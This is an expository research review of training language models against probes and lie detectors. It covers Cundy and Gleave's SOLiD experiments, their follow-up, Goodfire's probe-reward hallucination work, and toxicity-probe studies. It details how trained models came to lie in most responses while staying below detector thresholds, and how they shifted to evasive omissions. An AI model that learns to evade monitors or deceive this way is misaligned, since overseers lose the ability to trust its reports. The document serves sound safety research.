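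The order of training also matters. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that developers should not train a model's capabilities during or after training on interpretability techniques, because the model would relearn the bad behaviour in a sneakier form. In the four-response example, later training on test results would again reward hacks, and the hacks left in the model would be the ones the probe misses.

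### Using the score to label preferences

A developer can also use a monitor to compare responses. For each prompt, the response with the better score becomes the "chosen" one and another becomes the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

−log sigmoid(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ is the original model, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to it. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

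The monitor's score only determines which response is y⁺. It doesn't appear in the formula, so training can't differentiate through the monitor. The size of the score difference doesn't matter either, so a pair with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as one with scores of 0.01 and 0.99. If the monitor misses a lie, the lie can become the chosen response, as could happen with the simulated labellers in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment.

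Wehner and Fritz tried this method too. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the ones the probe rated least and most toxic became the chosen and rejected responses. DPO on these pairs lowered the toxicity rate from 23% to 14%. DPO on pairs labelled by a text classifier lowered it to 11%, a difference of only three responses on the 100 test prompts.

The probe used for training still had an AUROC of 0.977 afterwards, and newly fitted probes reached 0.926. After training on the text classifier's labels, newly fitted probes reached only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages a model to keep the features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, while a differentiable penalty lets the model evade the probe directly.

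A simpler explanation for why the probe might still work is that Wehner and Fritz labelled every pair before training, using the original model's activations, so later changes in those activations could not improve a response's label. Labelling in advance also limits the search, because DPO can reinforce only responses that the original model has already written. But the text classifier's labels were also fixed in advance, so this doesn't explain why training on them made toxicity harder to detect. Wehner and Fritz also could not determine whether probe-based DPO had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic wording.

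### Picking among samples and training runs

A system can pick among samples without changing the language model's weights. *Q-Probe* (2024), an early example of a related method, fits a probe to predict an answer's reward and uses the predictions to determine how the system samples answers.

If the developer fine-tunes the model on the responses that pass the monitor, the weights change. Each response y that passes contributes ∇log π(y) to the update, and each one that fails contributes nothing. This is the same as the reinforcement learning update R ∇log π(y), where the reward R is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Filtering training data with a monitor is therefore a form of reinforcement learning, and the model is trained to imitate any deceptive response that passes.

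Developers can select among whole training runs too. In a comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a reader considers a company that keeps training new models until its monitor finds nothing wrong. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 40% chance of a misaligned one that the monitor catches, and a 10% chance of a misaligned one that it misses. The company will end up with a misaligned model 0.1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17%, of the time. On this view, training directly on the monitor's signal is worthwhile only if it produces undetected misalignment less often than that. The essay's author replied that a single model can behave well on some occasions and badly on others, so the comparison should be about how training changes these tendencies.

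Another comment there proposes a more cautious use of the score. The developer tracks reward hacking during training without penalizing it, and pauses training if it rises. They find the tasks responsible, fix the faulty tests, and resume from a version of the model saved before the hacking began. The monitor influences which tasks the model trains on, but no response gets a higher reward for escaping detection. A hack the monitor misses may still spread because it passes a faulty test, as it would without a monitor.

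### What does a frozen copy prevent?

If the monitor reads a frozen copy of the model, a given response gets the same score throughout training, so E[∇R] is zero. Policy-gradient methods already leave that term out, but the frozen copy also stops the model from evading the monitor indirectly, through representation drift. Suppose a lie scores 0.9 at the start of training, and drift later lowers its score on the trained model to 0.4. A monitor that reads the trained model would miss the lie, and training would reinforce it, whereas the lie would still score 0.9 on the frozen copy.

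*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* uses a frozen copy for this reason. The copy processes each task that the model in training writes, and the probe scores the copy's activations. This setup resembles an ordinary reward model, in which a separate network processes a response and turns its own activations into a score. It has a similar weakness, since the model can still learn to write text that gets too high a score.

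A frozen copy therefore does not prevent evasion through outputs, so developers who use one need other safeguards. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gates its main reward on a check of whether each task is valid. Prasad and colleagues used probe rewards to reduce hallucinations, and multiplied those rewards by another model's ratings of whether the output was legible and on topic.

The frozen copy may also lack facts that the model learned during training. If the trained model lies about one of them, the copy may process the lie without any internal sign that it is false. The trained model's own activations can also continue to drift, so a developer who plans to run the probe on that model after release still has to test whether it works there.

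### Could the reward leave the monitored part alone?

Policy-gradient updates still change the weights that produce a model's activations. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by Steven Byrnes, considers a design in which the reward does not directly update the part that the monitor reads, and uses the human brain as an example. People can feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes argues that the brain's reward system must respond to particular activity inside a learned model of the world. In that sense, the brain already trains on a signal from its own internal states.

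Byrnes attributes the survival of this signal to a separation between beliefs and desires. Beliefs change to improve predictions, while desires change in response to reward. In his simplified model, desires are a learned weighted sum over beliefs that scores how good each thought or plan is. The monitor reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward updates only the desires. A person may hate believing that a friend is ill, for example, but in this model the unpleasantness does not directly change the belief. Byrnes thinks large language models are very different in this respect, and he agrees with critics that straightforwardly training them on interpretability signals is almost certainly a very bad idea.

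Byrnes originally wrote that his arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the monitor. On 13 February 2026, he added a correction calling this oversimplified. Suppose the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, A, which triggers a deception probe, and B, which does not. Learning to predict would neither create B nor favour it. But if the system happens to try B, the reward will make it repeat B more often, just as training reinforces the undetected hack in the four-response example. A plan partway towards B could also earn some reward, so the system might reach B in steps. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than direct training of a language model, because the reward can't create B within the belief system.

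One reader suggested that compassion survives in people because an accurate model of others' feelings is useful for many other purposes. Byrnes replied that this usefulness preserves the knowledge but not its connection to the reward. People can understand that someone is angry and still have learned habits of attention that keep this from triggering an unpleasant reaction. The monitor then no longer responds to the belief, even though the belief is still accurate.

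Another reader proposed building the separation with gradient routing, a technique that restricts which parameters a training signal can update. Rewards based on interpretability would then change only the parameters responsible for desires. The reader acknowledged that such parameters may not exist in current models, that creating them might reduce performance, and that training might still work against the monitor indirectly. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks Byrnes's design as the most favourable option, followed by frozen copies, ordinary probe rewards and differentiation through the probe. It also predicts that the design will be hard to apply to language models, whose developers first train them to predict text and then adapt the same network in later stages.

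### Changing the activations instead of rewarding a score

Some methods use knowledge of a model's internal directions without rewarding any score. In concept ablation fine-tuning, developers identify a direction w that represents an unwanted concept and delete it from the activations while the model trains. The operation replaces h with

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

For the earlier example, with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and h = (2, −1, 0.5), w·h is 0.5 and ‖w‖² is 5.25. The new activations are about (1.90, −1.05, 0.69), and their dot product with w is zero. The later layers have to do the task without the direction of w, so training is less likely to produce a solution that depends on it.

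Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction instead. If the training data would push a model towards flattery, for example, developers add a flattery vector to its activations during training. The model can then fit the data without changing its weights as much towards flattery. Developers remove the vector afterwards, and the model should flatter less than it would have after ordinary training.

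Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that any such intervention creates pressure for gradient descent to find a way around it, and that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. The intervention has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it. If the model can also do well by learning what the developer wanted, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution harder than the wanted one.

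A model might fit a set of flawed answers either by learning to make that specific kind of mistake or by becoming generally malicious. Deleting a direction for malice could be enough to make the model learn the specific mistake instead, even if stronger optimization could recreate malice elsewhere in the activations. Nanda says his own work on concept ablation found that this seems to work to some extent. His argument also applies to probe penalties, which are more likely to work on tasks the model can solve honestly than on tasks where only an undetected hack earns the reward.

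## Does training with a lie detector make a model honest or evasive?

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment with simulated labellers, some training runs made the model more honest. Others produced models that lied in more than 85% of their responses, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. The outcome depended on the detector's true positive rate, the training method and the strength of the KL penalty.

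### The labelling scheme and the data

The procedure, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), assumes two kinds of labeller. Expensive labellers, such as experts with time to check the facts, recognize lies and prefer the truth, while cheap labellers can't recognize the lies and tend to prefer them. The developer uses a small number of labels from expensive labellers to fit a lie detector, which scores the remaining responses. Expensive labellers judge the responses it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.

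To test this, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example gives an AI assistant a role and a list of facts, including one it has some reason to hide. A user asks a question that bears on this fact, and the example includes one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one case, a company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The assistant's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The assistant reports the incident in the truthful answer and claims in the deceptive one that the system has been working normally. Other deceptive answers leave out, exaggerate or play down the sensitive fact. Because the prompt contains the facts, gaps in the model's knowledge of the world can't explain a false answer.

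The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. The detector was a logistic regression on activations from the model's middle layer. Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the examples for the detector, using 2,925 to fit it and 325 to choose its threshold. They kept another 5% for testing and trained the model on the remaining 58,500.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.993 and did not rely only on surface wording. It gave a lie probability above 0.9999 to one deceptive answer, which claimed that independent auditors had verified a company's environmental record. When the researchers changed a few words to make the answer true, the probability fell almost to zero. A Russian translation of the original lie scored 0.9998.

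### From rewards to preferences

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a formula. A truthful answer has a reward of 1, a lie that the detector misses has a reward of 2, and a lie that it flags has a reward of −1. For each pair, the simulated labeller picks the lie with probability

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)) = sigmoid(R_lie − R_truth).

An undetected lie scores 1 point higher than the truth, so the labeller prefers it in 73% of cases (sigmoid(1)). A detected lie scores 2 points lower than the truth, so the labeller prefers it in 12% of cases (sigmoid(−2)).

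Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the detected lie, which doesn't follow from their formula. In their summary of the work, *Avoiding AI Deception*, they report that labellers preferred the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, which matches the 12% from the formula. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report the same figure in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up that Cundy and Gleave co-wrote and that uses the same rewards. The 5% is therefore probably an error in the text rather than the rate in the data. A rate of 5% would require a reward gap of about 3 points, which is the gap between an undetected and a detected lie.

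### When does lying pay?

Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share t of its lies. The average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if t is below one third. Similarly, averaged over detected and undetected lies, the labellers prefer the lie in more than half of the pairs only if t is below about 38%.

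| Detector's TPR | Average reward for lying | Pairs in which labellers prefer the lie | Undetected lies among 58,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 61% | 46,800 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 43% | 29,250 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 30% | 17,550 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18% | 5,850 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 13% | 585 |

The models trained with reinforcement learning lied in most of their responses at detection rates up to about 70%, even though by this calculation a detector that catches half of all lies should be more than enough. At a 70% detection rate, an average lie from the dataset gets a negative reward, so the models must have learned which lies the detector misses.

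If a share q of a model's lies gets past the detector, lying earns an average of 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, which exceeds the reward of 1 for honesty when q is above two thirds. At a detection rate of 70%, only 30% of the dataset's lies pass, so to gain from lying, a model has to find lies that pass more than twice as often. The trained models did much better than that. When Cundy and Gleave ran each model's responses through the same detector, at the threshold they had used for labelling, the responses passed with very high probability.

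The break-even points depend on rewards that the researchers chose. If an undetected lie were worth 1.2 instead of 2, cheap labellers would prefer it to the truth only 55% of the time. Indiscriminate lying would then earn more than honesty only at detection rates below 9%, and a model that lied selectively would need 91% of its lies to go undetected. With a reward of 4, labellers would prefer the undetected lie 95% of the time, and lying could earn more than honesty even if the detector caught nearly 60% of the lies. No one has measured how strongly real labellers prefer the lies they fail to notice in this setting, so the experiment can't establish a detection rate that is safe in general.

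The same formula shows why the scheme might appeal to developers despite this risk. Cundy and Gleave consider a set of 120,000 responses in which 10% are lies. Finding 300 lies to fit a detector takes about 3,000 expert labels. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% then flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 honest responses for experts to label, for a total of 18,000 labels. If the developer used those 18,000 labels on randomly chosen responses, the experts would see only 15% of the lies, and lying would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average. (The paper gives 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) With the detector, lying earns −0.4 on average if the model doesn't adapt to the detector.

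### How accurate does the detector have to be?

The detector affected only the labels, so the model being trained never received the detector's score. Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained a separate reward model to predict the labellers' preferences, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The reward model had to learn which lies get past the detector from thousands of noisy choices between pairs of answers.

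This helps explain why the true positive rate matters so much. At 70%, the training data contain 17,550 undetected lies for the reward model to learn from, but at 99% they contain only 585. With so few examples, the reward model tends to treat every lie as a detected one, so the model being trained has little to gain by lying.

The change from honest to deceptive models was abrupt. Cundy and Gleave report that the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%, although an appendix places the switch at around 60%. Models trained with detectors whose true positive rate was above 90% were mostly honest at all three sizes tested, from one to eight billion parameters. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in about 22% of its responses, often in scenarios where outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie. One model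 trained with a detector that had a 95% true positive rate lied in 8%, so the training had reduced its lying.

To simulate a more capable reward model, the researchers gave the reward model the true reward of each response instead of only the labellers' choices. This reward model learned more about the detector, whose true positive rate now had to be about 75%, rather than 60%, for training to produce honest models. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognized rose only from about 35% to 55%, but the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition fully explains such a large increase.

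The two-thirds condition may explain this. A model gains nothing from lying until the reward model assigns a probability of at least two-thirds to some kind of lie passing. Above that threshold, such a lie scores higher than the truth, and reinforcement learning favours it on every prompt where the model can use it. A small improvement in the reward model can therefore change the model's behaviour completely.

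### Exploration

The results so far come from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt, such as the four programs in the earlier coding example. Cundy and Gleave had the model write eight responses to each prompt. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just written, so training can reinforce any lie that the reward model scores highly.

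The researchers also trained models with DPO, which is off-policy here because it learns from the fixed answers in DolusChat. These models lied in under 25% of responses at realistic true positive rates. Deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, without the sudden jump. A DPO-trained model sees one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, so it has little chance to learn which features of an answer get a lie past the detector.

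Cundy and Gleave compare the DPO results with a model that lies as often as the labellers prefer lies. By their figures, this model's deception rate would fall in a straight line from 73% with a useless detector to 5% with a perfect one. With the perfect-detector endpoint corrected to 12%, the line gives 23% at a true positive rate of 82%, where one DPO-trained model lied in 15% of its responses. This gap is larger than the paper's figures imply, but there is still no sign that the DPO-trained models learned to lie selectively.

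GRPO also uses a separate reward model and DPO does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate exploration as the cause. DPO tends to achieve less than on-policy methods in ordinary training too, though Cundy and Gleave note that the difference is not usually so large. A developer who chooses DPO for safety may be giving up some of the improvement that the training was for, and this loss can't be measured with DolusChat because the dataset doesn't rate how helpful the answers are.

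### The KL penalty

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a KL penalty kept the GRPO-trained models close to a reference model that had been fine-tuned on the preferred responses. This reference model had not learned to lie at a substantial rate, so the penalty discouraged the policy from becoming deceptive as well as from writing unnatural text.

When the detector's true positive rate was about 68%, the outcome depended on the penalty's strength, β. Around 90% of responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. When the true positive rate was about 91%, β made much less difference, apparently because the reward model had learned little about which lies the detector misses. Changing β had no significant effect on models trained with DPO.

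A simplified calculation shows how the penalty can prevent evasion. Suppose the reward model reproduces the rewards exactly, so that replacing true answers with undetected lies gains 1 point, and the reference model writes such lies with probability q. A policy that writes only undetected lies incurs a penalty of β · log(1/q). With β at 1, switching to these lies increases the net reward only if q is above about 37%. With β at 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the threshold is about 1 in 22,000. An honest reference model therefore protects best against evasion when β is large and the model rarely writes undetected lies.

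Very weak penalties damaged the writing too. At a β of 0.001, every response followed the same template, with a few phrases changed to suit the question, which a developer would notice immediately. At the default of 0.1, the responses were varied and fluent but could still be deceptive. Cundy and Gleave also warn that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower values of β, so the protection may not be available where it is most needed.

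### What did the undetected lies look like to the detector?

For three of their trained models, Cundy and Gleave compared the detector's scores for 100 responses per model with its scores for the truthful and deceptive answers in the dataset.

| Training method | TPR during labelling | Responses that were lies | Detector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Very similar to those of truthful answers |
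| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Almost all below the threshold, but many far above those of truthful answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly higher than those of truthful answers |

The model that lied 93% of the time had learned to keep its lies below the detector's threshold, not to make them look honest. The labels record only whether the detector flagged a response, so training did not push a lie's score any lower once it was below the threshold. The developer could catch many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms.

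A lower threshold would work less well for the DPO-trained model. Its scores were elevated even though 85% of its responses were truthful, so the developer would mostly flag honest answers. Unusually high scores after training aren't enough for a developer to conclude that the model has become deceptive.

All these scores come from the original model's activations, so the trained model evaded the detector through its outputs. Training gave it no direct incentive to hide anything in its own activations, because they never affected a label. The lies the detector missed were often evasive or partly true.

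Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted the detector on the trained model's activations, using models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how many lies it missed. The results matched the original detector's at every true positive rate they tested. This makes it unlikely that representation drift had distorted the measurements. It also means that refitting the detector on the same kind of examples didn't recover the lies the original had missed.

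### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size, though they had reasons to expect one in either direction. Detectors work better on larger models: AUROC rose from 0.981 at one billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. But larger reward models learn from fewer examples, so they might learn which lies escape detection even when a good detector leaves few such lies in the data.

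Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiment with a closely related algorithm on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty continuously so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model. With a detector that had a true positive rate of 99%, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable only for detectors with a true positive rate of at least 80%. The largest model was also trained only once per setting.

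Part of this decline has little to do with the detector. Small models lie more even before training, partly because they invent facts that aren't in the prompt. The smallest models initially gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's deception rate predicted the rate after training about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. This analysis is correlational, but it suggests that starting from a more honest model matters as much as preventing the reward model from learning which lies escape detection.

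As Cundy and Gleave had feared, larger reward models more consistently scored undetected lies above honest answers when detectors were at or below 80%. More honest reference models offset this while the KL penalty kept the trained models close to them. Training that lets the model move further from its reference model might lose this advantage.

In the follow-up, deception changed more gradually with detector quality than in the original study. In one comparison at a true positive rate of 70%, the eight-billion-parameter model lied in 57.5% of its responses by the original criteria, compared with over 85% in the original study. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how they controlled the KL penalty and to training the reward model for two passes through the data instead of four.

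The follow-up also found that the original criteria miss some lies. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge whether a response was deceptive. Cundy and Gleave checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 91. Their instructions had GPT-4o choose between truthful and deceptive, but the follow-up added an "ambiguous" category and told it to count omitting important details as deception. On the same 200 responses from the model trained at 70%, the new instructions raised the measured deception rate from 57.5% to 74%. The two sets of instructions produced different verdicts in 33 cases, and a human annotator who could not see the verdicts agreed with the stricter instructions in 28 of them.

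In one of these cases, a museum curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, and the assistant has a report that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit. The trained model describes other exhibits and never mentions the vase. Under the original instructions, GPT-4o judged this response truthful. Training against a detector may push a model towards such omissions, so an evaluation that checks only for false statements could count evasion as honesty.

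### Can the developer do without the expensive labellers?

Cundy and Gleave also tested SOLiD-Defer, a variant that gives every flagged response a reward of −1 without expert review. For 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expert labels. The results resembled those of the full procedure at true positive rates up to 90%, but above that one model lied much more often.

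The researchers suggested that false alarms caused this. In SOLiD-Defer, an honest answer that the detector flags gets the same penalty as a lie. The reward model can compare that answer with other honest ones and learn what triggers the detector regardless of the truth, which could help a model lie without being flagged.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect. When the detector's true positive rate was 90% or more, the cheaper version left about 10 to 20% undetected deception, much like the full version. The two remained close even when the detector flagged roughly half of all honest answers. The original increase came from preliminary results and may have been an accident of that run, but the two studies also used different KL settings and reward-model training, which could explain the discrepancy.

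### When the detector meets unfamiliar text

In the original study, the detector's examples and the training data came from the same dataset, but a developer will often have to fit a detector on one kind of text and apply it to another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by having the models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the DolusChat questions. A detector fitted on the original answers, when set to catch a high share of the deceptive responses, flagged more than half of the honest responses written by the eight-billion-parameter model. Fitting the detector on the model's own text largely solved the problem.

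They also fitted detectors on MASK, a separate set of 1,000 examples that tests whether models lie under pressure. When the true positive rate was high, these detectors left about as much undetected deception as the original ones. However, on Qwen models they flagged over 30% of honest answers at a true positive rate of 90%. Having experts review those answers would cancel much of the saving that makes the scheme attractive.

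Neither study used human labellers, and both compared only truthful answers with deceptive ones. Ordinary preference data contain many pairs in which both answers are honest and one is better. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that they did not test reasoning models, and that preference learning is a smaller part of training than it used to be, because developers increasingly reward models for results they can verify, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

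The detector also did much worse on lies the models told without being instructed to, though it separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually got the models to produce deceptive answers by adding an instruction to deceive, but some lies appeared without one. The test data for the eight-billion-parameter model included 271 such spontaneous lies among 2,979 deceptive answers. At the threshold in use, the detector caught 9% of that model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's.

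The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Many of the spontaneous lies are subtle, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer does, so some may hardly count as lies. But spontaneous lies are the kind a developer wants to prevent, and the true positive rates in these experiments mostly describe lies that someone wrote or requested for the purpose. If a detector caught only 9% of a model's lies, indiscriminate lying would earn an average of 1.73 under the original rewards, compared with 1 for the truth, so the model could earn more by lying without learning to evade the detector.

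## Can a probe serve as a reward and still work afterwards?

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector influenced training only by changing which answers the simulated labellers preferred. Other researchers have used a probe's score directly as the reward, with mixed results. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, used probes to train a model to correct its own false claims and found no sign that the probes had stopped working. Two Stanford students tried a similar method on arithmetic problems, and their model learned to sound methodical while getting more answers wrong.

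### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a language model presents as fact. Checking such claims takes a lot of work because a person or a model with web access has to look each one up. The Goodfire team did most of this checking before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web searches to check about five million claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. It marked 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. The team then fitted probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations, so they could compute the reward without web searches.

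The finished system works in four steps:

1. Gemma writes a long answer, which typically contains about 64 checkable claims. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and the system flags any claim that scores at least 0.7.
3. The system shows Gemma the flagged claim in a separate prompt. Gemma can stand by the claim, correct it by supplying the right fact, or retract it.
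4. A further probe estimates the probability that Gemma's response has resolved the error. The team fitted one such probe for corrections and another for retractions.

In one answer, Gemma began to write that the case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* involved a raid on a logging operation. After the system flagged this, Gemma wrote that there had been no such raid and that the government had seized the company's records.

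During training, the probes read a frozen copy of Gemma. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and relevance, which in practice work as pass-or-fail checks. An unreadable response gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0, whatever the probe's score. A response that passes gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The system multiplies the score of a retraction by 0.65 because retractions are easier. For example, a specific correction that scores 0.8 earns 0.8, while a retraction that scores 0.9 earns at most about 0.59. None of the ratings measures whether a correction is true, so the model learns about truth only from the probes.

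Training first pushed Gemma towards retracting errors, which was easier than correcting them. Over the first 60 steps, the share of correctly flagged errors that it successfully retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it corrected fell from 4% to under 3%. A penalty that grew whenever retractions made up more than 40% of all corrections and retractions reversed this trend. After 360 steps, Gemma successfully corrected 17% of these errors and retracted 36%.

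### What produced the 58% reduction?

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucinations when the trained model is used with the probes still running. The system inserts each correction into the answer as Gemma writes, and Gemma continues from the corrected text. The system also generates 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote decides whether to correct, retract or stand by the claim, and a probe picks the best candidate of the winning kind.

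The paper's detailed results, averaged over three runs, show how much each part contributes. Errors in this table are false claims that remain unresolved, plus true claims that Gemma wrongly "corrected" or retracted.

| Setup | Errors per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained model with probes and inserted corrections | 12.0 | 31% |
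| Trained model with probes and inserted corrections | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 responses | 7.4 | 58% |

More than half of the 58-point reduction requires no training. Training adds about 25 points, and choosing among 32 responses adds just over one. Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 points differently, attributing 10 to the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 to the corrections themselves, and 35 to the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. Goodfire acknowledges in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Features as Rewards*, that inserting corrections cuts later errors by about 25% even in the untrained model.

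The reward applied only to Gemma's responses about flagged claims, so the 10% improvement in its ordinary answers is a side effect. Those answers still contained about 63 claims each, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. In a blind comparison of roughly 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 51% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

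The probes also worked better than two alternatives. In a single run, fine-tuning Gemma directly on the reward probes' training data reduced hallucinations by 39% with the full system but did not improve ordinary answers. In an earlier version of the project, the team rewarded Gemma according to its own written ratings of its corrections, and it hallucinated more. The activations evidently contained information about the corrections that was missing from the written ratings. For the first 300 steps, computing the probe rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 or more for web searches by Gemini.

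### How well did Goodfire's probes hold up?

The best evidence that Gemma didn't simply learn to fool the probes comes from grading by Gemini, which wasn't used to compute the rewards. According to that grading, Gemma resolved 52% of correctly flagged errors, up from 17%. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, using the same prompts and tools, so the evaluation would share any systematic mistakes in those labels. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

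The probes that find false claims caught 61% of them when run on the trained model's own activations, compared with 62% before training, and 88% of the claims they flagged were false. This test is less demanding than it looks because the reward never depended on whether those probes flagged a claim.

The correction and retraction probes had directly supplied the reward during training. To test whether they still worked, the team used them to choose among 32 responses, once with the probes reading the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. Gemma resolved about 55% of the flagged errors in both cases. So training had not shifted the activations in a way that mattered for this choice, and a developer doesn't need to keep the original model running alongside the trained one.

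However, a single response, taken without any selection, already resolved 52%. Even if the probes had become useless on the trained model's activations, the success rate might have fallen by only about three points. Before training, choosing among 32 responses had raised the rate from 17% to 31%, although part of that gain came from the majority vote, which removed responses in which Gemma stood by false claims. The smaller gain after training could mean that Gemma had already learned most of what it could from the probes, or that the remaining differences in score were no longer closely related to truth. Comparing the probes' scores with Gemini's verdicts on the trained model's responses would help to distinguish these explanations, but the team compared only success rates.

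Training had one clear unwanted effect. When the system wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model stood by it 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, since the reward didn't encourage it to. The team had also fitted the reward probes only on responses to false claims, so the probes had no examples of a model "correcting" something true. The system wrongly flagged only about one true claim per answer, which limited the damage, but a less precise detector would make it worse. In about 3% of answers, an incorrect intervention derailed the text. Later in its answer about *Silverthorne*, Gemma said it didn't know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

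Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but accept that further optimization might change this. The blog post makes the stronger claim that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't establish that, because the frozen copy meant that changing representations earned no reward. Goodfire describes the result as only a first data point. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, the company has since reproduced the method on its training platform, Silico, which revived a dispute over whether developers should train on such signals at all.

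### Do several probes or new ones help?

Wehner and Fritz tested more directly how well probes classify text after training. They used toxicity probes in two ways, as a differentiable penalty during fine-tuning and as a source of preference labels for DPO. In each case they tested the probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two new probes fitted to the trained model's activations. They also tried training against ten probes instead of one.

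| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

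New probes recovered the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, so Wehner and Fritz conclude that a diverse set of probes is largely unnecessary if the developer can fit new ones afterwards. Their DPO results support this less, because the new probes did slightly or considerably worse than the held-out ones in all three DPO conditions. This is possibly because a less toxic model produces fewer toxic examples to train new probes on. At a toxicity rate of 11%, a set of 500 responses contains only about 55.

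Training with ten probes coincided with better detection after DPO, where the held-out AUROC rose from 0.938 to 0.994, but not after fine-tuning. With one run per condition, the improvement may be due to chance. The ten probes were also less diverse than they appear, because they all read the same layer and learned from the same text classifier's labels, so they could share that classifier's mistakes. They did differ in their training data, with a different set of 500 examples for each, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

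How fine-tuning combines the ten probes may matter too. When Wehner and Fritz cycled through the probes one at a time, 32% to 37% of responses were toxic, depending on the strength of the penalty. The rates were mostly higher when they averaged the ten scores, but with only 100 test prompts, a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

A probe with a good AUROC can still need a new threshold. Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and harmless text while mostly preserving the order of the scores. AUROC depends only on that order, so it wouldn't reveal the shift, but an operator who kept the old threshold would miss more toxic responses.

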